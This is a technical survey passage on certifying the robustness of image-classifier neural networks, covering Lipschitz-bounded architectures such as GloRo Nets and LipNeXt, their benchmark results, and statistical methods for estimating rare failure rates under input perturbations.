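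If a property is true by less than the tolerance, one tool can correctly prove it while another submits a counterexample that counts as valid. In 2026, the organisers therefore required the input to meet its constraints exactly. A counterexample that violated the property only within an output tolerance of 10⁻⁴ still earned points, but it no longer counted as proof that another tool was wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to a border still depend on the software that runs the network.

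One remedy is to require a margin larger than any possible rounding error. In single precision, a sum of n products is off by at most about n · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition. For a neuron with 784 weights of size 0.05 and inputs between 0 and 1, this bound is about 0.002. The verifier must carry the error through all later layers, where it can grow. In the example with 2²⁴, the bound is about 6, so the verifier would correctly not rely on the result being 1.

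Designers can also fix the deployed hardware, software and order of operations, and verify the exact calculation the network will perform. This is harder than reasoning about real numbers, and any later change to that setup may invalidate the proof. Networks that use only integers avoid part of the problem, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no number exceeds the available range.

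## Networks trained to carry a global bound

Designers can avoid most of the work of a global proof by building a network with a known, small Lipschitz constant. The constant holds for every input, so they compute it once after training and can then certify any later input with little extra computation. If the network also abstains on inputs it cannot certify, its remaining answers satisfy a global robustness property.

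### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

Let K be a number such that one label's lead over another never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. If an attacker moves an input x by a distance d, the predicted label's lead over any other label falls by at most K·d. The label cannot change while K·d is below the margin, which gives

certified radius = margin(x) / K.

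In the small network, K is 2 in the L-infinity norm, because f changes by at most twice the perturbation and the other score is constant. At (0.65, 0.3), f is 1.3, so the margin is 0.3 and the certified radius is 0.15. This proves robustness for the query with ε = 0.1, for which the simple bound calculation in the first section returned "unknown". In this network, the certified radius equals the exact distance to the border at every point of the square, but in general it is only a lower bound on that distance.

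Researchers often start from a Lipschitz constant L for the scores. In the L-infinity norm, K = 2L, because one score can fall by L·d while another rises by the same amount. In the L2 norm, the vector of score changes has length at most L·d. If one score falls by a and another rises by a, that length is √2·a, so a is at most L·d/√2. The lead then changes by at most 2a = √2·L·d, which gives K = √2·L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for other norms and notes that the margin comes from a single forward pass.

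### Multiplying layer norms

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but computing an upper bound takes little compute. The norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can enlarge a change in its input. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so the product of the layer norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

In the L-infinity norm, a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron. Each hidden neuron of the small network has two weights of size 1, so the hidden layer has norm 2. The output adds the two neurons, so the output layer also has norm 2. The product of the norms is 4, but the network's true Lipschitz constant is 2. The product is too large because no perturbation of size ε can change the inputs of both hidden neurons by 2ε. Raising both network inputs by ε changes the first neuron's input by 2ε and leaves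 the second's unchanged, while raising one and lowering the other by ε does the reverse.

With K = 4, the certified radius at (0.65, 0.3) drops from 0.15 to 0.075, which is too small to certify ε = 0.1.

The same calculation is exact in the L2 norm because the hidden weight matrix is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths. The hidden layer therefore lengthens every change by a factor of √2, and the output layer lengthens a change by at most √2. The product is 2, which is the true constant.

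Ordinary training doesn't produce such matrices, and the error compounds with depth. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) found that the product exceeded 10 million for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Even a margin of 10 would then give a certified radius below one millionth.

### A score for abstaining

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's remedy is to make the bound part of the network. Their GloRo Nets have an extra output for "no answer". If j is the predicted label and K_ij bounds how fast the difference between scores i and j can change, the extra score is

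s_abstain = max over i ≠ j of (s_i + K_ij · ε).

The score s_abstain is the highest that any other class could reach if the whole change in the gap between its score and s_j were added to its own score. The network answers j only if s_j is higher than s_abstain, in which case no perturbation of size ε can change the label.

For the small network with ε = 0.1 in the L-infinity norm, K_ij · ε is 0.2:

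- At (0.65, 0.3), the score of A is 1.3 and the abstain score is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, so the network answers A.
- At (0.55, 0.2), the score of A is 1.1 and the abstain score is again 1.2, so the network abstains.
- At (0.2, 0.1), the score of B is 1 and the abstain score is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the network answers B.

The network answers on 72% of the square. If it used the layer product of 4 instead of the true constant, it would answer on only 48%. Both versions are sound, but a loose bound makes the network abstain unnecessarily.

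### Abstention as a global property

Leino and colleagues call a network with an abstain option globally robust if

for every x and y with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε: the network gives both the same label, or abstains on at least one of them.

The definition allows the label to change between regions, provided that a band of abstentions separates them. GloRo Nets satisfy it at twice the radius they certify. If a network certified two inputs with different labels at radius ε and they were at most 2ε apart, the point halfway between them would be within ε of both and would need both labels. Certified inputs with different labels are therefore more than 2ε apart.

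This is the two-sided confidence property at 2ε, with "accepted" in place of "confidence above τ". Unlike a confidence threshold, the acceptance rule doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 also multiplies K by 10, so the network accepts the same inputs.

The rule is also a margin threshold. A network that accepts every input with a margin above K·ε meets Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's condition for any δ above K·ε, so no search is needed to find such a δ. Their verifier searches for the smallest δ that works, which may be much lower than K·ε.

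A confidence property with a fixed threshold may be false, so a verifier has to check it, whereas the abstention property holds for every network with a valid bound K, even one with random weights. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a bound of 10 million would satisfy it by abstaining on almost every input, so the achievement is in training a network that still answers often.

### Training against the bound

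To train a GloRo Net, Leino and colleagues treat abstaining as an additional class that is never the correct answer, and then use an ordinary classification loss. The network incurs a high loss on an input unless it is both right and certified. Training can reduce this loss by widening the margin or by lowering K, so it discourages steepness that the task doesn't need. They got better results from a loss with two terms:

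cross-entropy of the original scores + λ · (difference between the softmax probabilities with and without the abstain score).

The first term rewards correct answers and the second rewards certifiable ones, with λ setting the balance.

Each training step needs the norm of every layer. In L2 this is the spectral norm, which the power method estimates by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the weight matrix and its transpose. This turns the vector towards the direction that the layer stretches most. A few repetitions per step are enough because the weights change slowly and the method can continue from the previous vector. After training, the power method runs until it converges, and the resulting norms can be reused for every input. GROCET, the verifier described earlier, can also supply a global bound for training.

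A network can be steep in one place and flat in another, so a single global constant may certify fewer inputs than a separate local constant for the neighbourhood of each input. However, Leino and colleagues prove that for any finite set of points that a network can certify with local constants, another network can classify them in the same way and certify all of them with one global constant. The proof uses a score that grows steadily with the distance from the border of a nearest-neighbour classifier, so it is equally steep everywhere. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a network, or that it would classify new inputs well.

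On CIFAR-10, this training reduced the upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant from more than 10 million to 15.8. A search for the network's steepest slope found one of 11.0, so the true constant lies between 11.0 and 15.8. Calculating it exactly could have raised certified accuracy from 58% to at most about 64%.

All the results below are for L2 perturbations.

| Test case | ε | Accuracy without perturbations | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
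|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

The same CIFAR-10 architecture reached 85.7% accuracy with ordinary training, so training for the guarantee lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds, compared with more than ten hours for randomized smoothing.

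### When the bound is wrong

Each certified radius is calculated by dividing by K, so underestimating K makes every radius too large. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to exploit this or a related weakness in the published GloRo code.

In one example, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. The two changes cancel out, so the network behaves as before. But the certification code mishandled very small weights, computed a tiny Lipschitz constant, and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

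A second bug made the code certify any input whose scores were all equal, at any ε, although such an input lies exactly on a border. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by gradient descent. The third problem was that rounding could turn the computed constant into zero.

The power method approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early makes K too small. Tobler and colleagues therefore used a slower method that gives an upper bound at every stage, and computed with exact fractions. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language that can check a proof that code is correct. Some floating-point issues remain, but the proof rules out bugs like those in the GloRo code.

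### Layers that preserve length

Later designs make each layer's norm 1 in advance, so the product is 1 however deep the network is. An orthogonal matrix does this without shrinking any change, which helps to keep the bound tight. Brau and colleagues distinguish designs by how they keep the matrices orthogonal:

- A penalty in the loss can push each matrix towards orthogonality. It gets close but doesn't guarantee an exact result.
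- A formula can turn unconstrained numbers into an orthogonal matrix. With two dimensions, for example, training can adjust an angle θ, and the layer uses the matrix that rotates by θ. The Cayley transform and the matrix exponential do the same in higher dimensions.
- The training algorithm can start from an orthogonal matrix and only ever multiply it by small rotations.

Convolutions are harder to constrain than ordinary matrices, though the extra computation can be small. *Orthogonium* (2025), a software library of constrained convolutions, reports that training on ImageNet-sized problems is about 10% slower than with ordinary convolutions.

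The activation function also affects how tight the bound is. Computing |z| as ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) takes two layers with an L2 norm of √2 each, so the product of the norms is 2, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Many designs therefore replace ReLU with MinMax, which takes two values and returns the larger and then the smaller. MinMax only reorders its inputs, so it preserves their L2 norm. In Leino and colleagues' experiments, switching from ReLU to MinMax raised certified accuracy by several percentage points.

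*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the third approach, with small rotations. An exact rotation requires a matrix exponential, which is slow to compute, but the first few terms of its series are accurate enough when the rotations are small. Once per pass through the data, the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution preserves the length of every change only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. (The proof assumes that pixels leaving one edge reappear at the opposite one.) LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, it could not combine information from neighbouring pixels, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 85.0%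 to 62.2%.

### Distance-based networks for L-infinity

Orthogonal matrices preserve L2 length, but they can enlarge a change in the L-infinity norm. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the change (0.1, 0.1) into one of about 0.14 in a single coordinate. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replaces the weighted sum altogether. Each neuron computes

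‖z − w‖ + b,

the L-infinity distance between its input z and a stored vector w, plus a constant. If every coordinate of z changes by at most ε, the distance also changes by at most ε. Every value passed to the next layer has therefore changed by at most ε, and the same argument applies there. The Lipschitz constant is 1 whatever the values of w and b, so the certified radius is half the margin.

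These networks can certify any dataset in which examples of different classes are more than 2ε apart. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) gives a two-layer construction in which each first-layer neuron measures the distance to one stored example. The score of a class is minus the distance to its nearest example. At a stored example, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores below −2ε, so the certified radius exceeds ε. This is a nearest-neighbour classifier, and perfect results on stored examples are weak evidence of its accuracy on new images. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) describes SortNet, in which neurons sort their inputs before adding them up, and proves that it includes distance-based networks as a special case.

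### Results in 2025 and 2026

Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with several earlier designs on CIFAR-10. AOL and SLL have nearly orthogonal layers, LiResNet penalises large layer norms during training, and BRONet, from 2025, uses orthogonal convolutions. The parameter count for GloRo can be calculated from its layer sizes. All perturbation sizes are measured in the L2 norm.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy without perturbations | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
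|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo (2021) | 2.3 million | 77.0% | 58.4% | Not given |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, with synthetic images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
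| LipNeXt, with synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 23 percentage points in five years. Much of this gain came from additional training images produced by a generative model. These images added almost 8 points to BRONet's certified accuracy without making the network larger, whereas quadrupling the size of LipNeXt added 2 points at 36/255 and removed almost 3 at 108/255. Brau and colleagues report that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so further gains from data will require adding more and more images.

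On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two L2 perturbation sizes:

| Network | Parameters | ε | Accuracy without perturbations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, with synthetic images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
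| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that certification can benefit from larger networks. The evidence is clearest at ε = 1, where making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes from 22.9% to 30.0%. At ε = 36/255, the largest LipNeXt is only half a percentage point ahead of a BRONet with less than a twentieth of its parameters, although the BRONet was also trained on synthetic images.

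### Is global robustness attainable at scale?

If the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt abstains on every input it cannot certify at an L2 radius of 36/255, it has a global guarantee that no two possible images it accepts and labels differently are within 72/255 of each other in L2. Size alone therefore does not prevent a global guarantee if the architecture and training are designed for it.

This approach doesn't help much with existing networks, because the product of their layers' Lipschitz constants is far too large. It also excludes the standard transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer's attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so the effect of a small change can grow with the magnitude of the input, and no Lipschitz constant holds over the whole input space. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to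 those of convolutional networks.

The certified perturbations are small. An L2 perturbation of 36/255 spread equally over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 0.65 of a brightness level. On ImageNet, the change is about 0.09 of a level, or 0.66 at ε = 1. Training for larger radii also reduces ordinary accuracy. The largest LipNeXt classified 57.0% of unperturbed ImageNet images correctly when trained for a radius of 36/255, but 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. For comparison, randomized smoothing certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5.

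Most of these guarantees are for L2. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the best methods for that norm, but an L2 certificate gives only a weak L-infinity guarantee. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 is an L2 perturbation of about 111/255. The best LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of test images at 108/255, so it would certify at most 55.8% at 111/255. De Palma and colleagues trained a network for L-infinity perturbations of 2/255 and certified about 64% of test images, using a separate proof for each one.

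Finally, the global property doesn't guarantee how often the network will answer. LipNeXt with two billion parameters gave correct, certified labels for 41.2% of the ImageNet test images. It labeled another 15.8% correctly but without a certificate, so a system that requires certificates would abstain on them. On unfamiliar inputs, the network may abstain much more often without violating its guarantee.

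## Statistical guarantees over a distribution of inputs

A statistical guarantee puts an upper bound on how often a network fails on inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. Researchers estimate the failure rate by running the network on a sample of these inputs. They can do this for networks far too large for a global proof, and even for networks whose weights are secret. The guarantee allows some failures and covers only inputs from that distribution.

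### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Researchers have used the term "global robustness" for several statistical quantities. Let D be the distribution of inputs, and let r(x) be the safe radius of x, the largest radius within which no perturbation changes the label of x.

- The average safe radius is the mean of r(x) over a dataset T, or (1/|T|) · Σ r(x).
- The adversarial failure rate is the probability that a random input has any adversarial example: P[some y with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε has class(y) ≠ class(x)], with x drawn from D.
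- The random failure rate is the probability that a random perturbation of a random input changes the label: P[class(y) ≠ class(x)], with x drawn from D and y drawn uniformly from the inputs within ε of x.

If the small network's inputs are spread evenly over the square and ε is 0.1 in the L-infinity norm, the average safe radius is 0.21, the adversarial failure rate is 28% and the random failure rate is about 6%.

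The adversarial failure rate still applies when an attacker chooses the perturbation, as long as the attacker doesn't also choose the original input. An attacker who can choose from a million images will find about 1,000 vulnerable ones even if the rate is 0.1%. The average safe radius also accounts for the worst perturbation of each input, but very different networks can have the same average. The average is 0.21 for a network with a safe radius of 0.21 at every input, and also for one with a radius of zero at half its inputs and 0.42 at the rest.

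The random failure rate is almost useless against an attacker, especially in high dimensions. Take a two-class linear classifier with 784 inputs, each of which changes the margin at the same rate w. An attacker can change the margin by 784·wε. In a random perturbation, most of the changes cancel out, so the total change has a standard deviation of only about 16·wε. If an input's margin is ten times this standard deviation, fewer than one in 10²¹ random perturbations change its label, but an attacker can change it with about a fifth of the allowed ε.

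### How many samples a guarantee needs

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. After 3,000 samples without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence (statistical confidence, not softmax confidence) that the rate is below 0.1%. This calculation is the simplest case of the exact binomial test that Mu and Lim use.

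If n samples produce no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million samples without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes 6.9 million samples with no failures. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) mentions an aviation standard under which an "extremely improbable" failure may have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per input would require about 3 billion samples without a failure.

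What a clean sample proves depends on how the designer checks each input:

| Check at each of 3,000 inputs | Conclusion at 95% confidence if every input passes |
|---|---|
| One random perturbation | The random failure rate is below 0.1% |
| An attack | This attack succeeds on fewer than 0.1% of inputs |
| A sound local proof | The adversarial failure rate is below 0.1% |

An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, and a larger sample doesn't change that.

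A sound verifier gives a valid upper bound on the failure rate, because the designer can count every unresolved query as a failure. But verifying enough inputs can take too long. At 100 seconds per proof, one machine needs three and a half days for 3,000 inputs and more than nine years for 3 million. The designer may also have too few inputs. The MNIST test set, for example, has only 10,000 images.

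The same reasoning turns certified accuracy into a guarantee about new inputs. De Palma and colleagues certified about 64% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255. With 95% confidence, at least 63% of new images from the same distribution would be correctly classified and certified, provided nobody used the test images to choose the network.

### Averaging the safe radius

*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues) measures the safe radius in the L0 distance, the number of pixels that differ. A changed pixel can take any value. The paper suggests this is a good model of physical attacks such as a sticker on a street sign.

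The tool DeepTRE tries a grid of values for every single pixel, then for every pair, and so on. The network's Lipschitz continuity limits how much the output can change between grid points. If no change to t pixels alters the label, t is a lower bound on the safe radius. For an upper bound, the tool combines the most damaging changes until the label changes. A 784-pixel image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels and 80 million triples, so the search quickly becomes slow.

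On 5,300 MNIST images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, the average safe radius was about 2.1 pixels. Trying only single pixels already gave an estimate of 1.97. Ruan and colleagues also obtained tight bounds for most of 2,400 full-sized images, using a network with tens of thousands of hidden neurons. These networks are much larger than exact global verifiers can usually handle, but the bounds apply only to the images in the dataset.

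### Extrapolating to rare failures

Levy and Katz's tool, RoMA, estimates how often random perturbations of one input cause a confident error, without needing millions of samples. It works as follows:

1. Perturb the input at random a few hundred times or more. For each copy, record the highest softmax confidence of any label other than the original one.
2. Test whether these values follow a normal distribution. If they don't, replace each value v by (v^λ − 1)/λ for a suitable λ, which is called a Box-Cox transformation, and test again. If this test fails too, return no result.
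3. Use the fitted normal curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong label would exceed a threshold.

For one CIFAR-10 image and a VGG-16 network, with ε = 0.04 in the L-infinity norm, the recorded values had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. Based on the fitted curve, about 4% of perturbations would produce values above a threshold of 0.6. For another image, which needed the transformation, the estimate was 0.02%.

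A failure rate of 4% is easy to measure by counting. The curve is useful when failures are too rare to appear in the sample, but then the sample contains no evidence about whether the curve is right. Levy and Katz argue that the test for normality guarantees soundness, but passing it means only that the samples don't clearly depart from a normal distribution. If confident errors occupy a separate region that makes up a millionth of the box, 10,000 samples will miss it 99% of the time, and the fitted curve won't account for it. Passing is also uncommon without a transformation. Fewer than 13% of the CIFAR-10 test images passed the normality test before one was applied.

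*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends RoMA to a whole class of inputs by running it on a sample of correctly classified images from the class and averaging the results. The paper defines its score by how far the network's outputs move, but RoMA measures how often random perturbations cause a confident change of label, so the score is closer to one minus that rate.

One test used a DenseNet with 797,788 parameters and 100 images from each CIFAR-10 class, with ε = 0.04. Testing each class took less than 21 minutes. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. A score of 99.52% means that roughly one random perturbation in 200 causes a failure, which is far above the failure rates that aviation allows.

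Levy and colleagues report that the probability of an error above five percentage points was less than 0.16% for every class. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sample average is far from the true mean, given the range of possible values. They set that range at five standard deviations on either side of the mean, assuming that the scores are normally distributed. This assumption matters a lot with only 100 images. An average of 99.52% could come from 99 images at 100% and one at 52%, which is nothing like a normal distribution. If scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the probability of overestimating the mean by more than five points is at most 61%. Even if the reported bound is correct, a five-point error margin is too wide to rank classes whose scores differ by less than 0.4 points.

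### Multi-level splitting

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, use a method that searches for rare failures step by step. The point (0.5998, 0.2) in the small network shows how it works. The label there is A, and with ε = 0.1 a random perturbation moves x1 to somewhere between 0.4998 and 0.6998. The label changes if x1 ends up at 0.5 or below, which happens once in 1,000 times. Multi-level splitting estimates this rate as follows:

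1. Draw 200 random perturbations and keep the 20 with the smallest margins. These have x1 below about 0.5198.
2. Copy the 20 survivors until there are 200 again, and move the copies around at random without letting x1 rise above that level. Keep the best 20, which now have x1 below about 0.5018.
3. Do the same again. The best 20 now have x1 below about 0.5, where the label changes.

Each of the three rounds kept a tenth of the points, so the estimated rate is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. Estimating a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ takes about 15 rounds. With 200 points and ten random moves per point in each round, that is roughly 30,000 forward passes. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁵ passes to find a single failure.

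Li and colleagues applied this to a network that recognises handwritten characters from 50 classes. A generative model drew the characters, so they could produce as many as they wanted, and the results looked like real writing rather than random noise. For each character, they estimated the share of random L-infinity perturbations that change the label. They reported for how many characters this share was below a given limit, t.

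Splitting took more than 100 seconds per character, so they ran it on only some characters. They also fitted a normal curve to the margins of every character, which is much faster. They then fitted a regression to the characters with both estimates and used it to correct the fast estimates for the others. The table shows their results for a time limit of about two hours.

| Method | Characters | Share below t = 10⁻⁵ | Share below t = 10⁻¹⁰ | Share below t = 10⁻¹⁵ |
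|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling, 100,000 perturbations each | 25 | 96.7% | No estimate | No estimate |
| Splitting on every character | 70 | 94.9% | 87.6% | 76.4% |
| Splitting on 60, regression for the rest | 800 | 95.0% | 86.4% | 73.5% |

For about 21% of the characters, random perturbations cause an error less than once in 100,000 tries but more than once in 10¹⁵. Ordinary random testing would almost never find these errors, but an attacker who follows the gradient might find them quickly. At least 26% of the characters therefore have adversarial examples, although 95% of all the characters look very safe under random perturbations.

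These figures are estimates, and the last one in the table had a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points over 30 repeated runs. Repeating the runs would not reveal any systematic error in the regression. Li and colleagues also found the fast estimate less reliable for larger perturbations.

### Proving where failures can occur

Another way to reduce the number of samples is to prove that most of the input space is safe and sample only the rest. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) proposed such an algorithm in *Robustness of Neural Networks*. They consider a network robust if the robustness condition holds with at least a chosen probability over the input distribution. Their algorithm first computes a region that contains every possible violation, using bounds like those in earlier sections. This region usually also contains safe inputs, so the algorithm then uses importance sampling, which draws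 more samples from suspicious regions and corrects for the uneven sampling.

Combining verification with sampling can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a verifier proves that all failures lie in a region that contains 0.1% of the distribution. If 3,000 random samples from that region produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the failure rate within it is below 0.1%, and the overall rate is below one in a million. The benefit disappears if the verifier's bounds are so loose that the region includes nearly the whole distribution. This is likely for large image networks, given how loose the global bounds on CIFAR-10 were.

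*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) uses a grid to track the probability density of the inputs through a network's layers, mostly in examples with few dimensions. A grid with ten cells per dimension has 100 cells for a two-dimensional input but 10⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image. *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026) proposes two alternatives to the grid.

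### Tower robustness

Mu and Lim object that a measure like the share of characters below t depends on an arbitrary limit, which makes networks hard to compare. They propose tower robustness, the probability that the network gives the correct label to a random perturbation of a random input:

P[class(y) = correct label of x], with x drawn from D and y drawn uniformly within ε of x.

This is ordinary accuracy on randomly perturbed inputs. The name comes from the tower law of probability, by which averaging over perturbations of each input and then over inputs gives the overall average. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on it, because a correctly classified input with a local robustness proof keeps the correct label under every perturbation. A designer can therefore count the inputs that have proofs and use statistical tests for the rest.

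The tests still use a limit κ on each input's failure rate and an error probability α, but only as steps towards a bound. If a share q of the inputs passes, tower robustness is at least

(1 − κ)(q − α)/(1 + α).

With Mu and Lim's default of 0.1 for both, this bound cannot exceed 74%, even if every input passes. Setting both to 0.01 raises the maximum to 97% but requires more samples per test.

Mu and Lim compared six training methods on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with ε = 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. The network trained with a method called CVaR had the highest lower bound on tower robustness, at more than 90.6%. Ordinary adversarial training came second, at slightly above 80%. A network trained to be easy to certify had one of the lowest bounds. Someone who chooses a network by tower robustness may therefore reject one with better proven protection against attackers.

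### When the sample doesn't match deployment

All these guarantees can fail if the deployed system's inputs come from a different distribution than the sample. Suppose the sample supports an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, but 1% of deployed inputs come from a source missing from the sample, such as a camera at night. If the network might fail on all of those inputs, the bound rises to about 1.1%. If instead the sample includes every kind of input, but some kinds are up to ten times as common in deployment, the bound rises to 1%.

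The gRoMA experiment shows how much the choice of sample matters. For the aeroplane class, Levy and colleagues used only pictures of the Airbus A320-200, and they expected a high score for that reason. Their score of 99.91% doesn't apply to aeroplanes in general. They acknowledge that the method needs representative samples and suggest that an expert in the application should supply them. Li and colleagues similarly argue that experts can build their knowledge into the model that generates the inputs. In both cases, the guarantee depends on the expert's judgement, which the statistical method cannot check.

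The samples must also be independent. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but they mostly show the same scene, so they provide much less information than 3,000 independent samples would.

### Rare failures and attackers

Levy and Katz accept that their method doesn't address attacks. They argue that a widely deployed aircraft system is more likely to encounter random disturbances, such as a scratched lens or a communication fault, than inputs crafted by an attacker. This argument is reasonable for systems that attackers cannot reach. But real disturbances rarely affect each pixel independently. A scratch changes a line of neighbouring pixels, so the designer should sample scratches instead of uniform noise.

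Li and colleagues reply that small failure rates can help against attackers too, because defences such as randomized smoothing work when errors are rare among noisy copies of an input. But smoothing protects only the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

### Sampling compared with exact bounds

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also compared their global verifier, VHAGaR, with random sampling. This method draws 70,000 random images and, like gRoMA, reports an average, whereas the dataset sampling described earlier takes the largest vulnerable margin it finds. Over all their experiments, VHAGaR's lower bounds were 25.6 times as high as those from random sampling and 9.2 times as high as those from dataset sampling. Sampling was about 116 times as fast as VHAGaR.

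The table shows the results for L-infinity perturbations with ε = 0.05, as percentages of the largest possible margin.

| Network | VHAGaR's lower and upper bound | Dataset sampling | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons | 57% and 58% | 26% | 7.0% ± 7.8 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | 23% and 44% | 12% | 3.4% ± 1.0 |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | 25% and 25% | 12% | 1.4% ± 0.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons | 30% and 59% | 16% | 6.1% ± 0.5 |

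The factor of 25.6 compares margins rather than failure rates, and an average measures something different from a maximum, so the factor doesn't measure gRoMA's error at its own task. But using the average as a safety threshold would be dangerous. For the MNIST network with 2,077 neurons, random sampling gives an average of 1.4% with an error of 0.02 points, yet some images with margins of about 25% can still lose their label.
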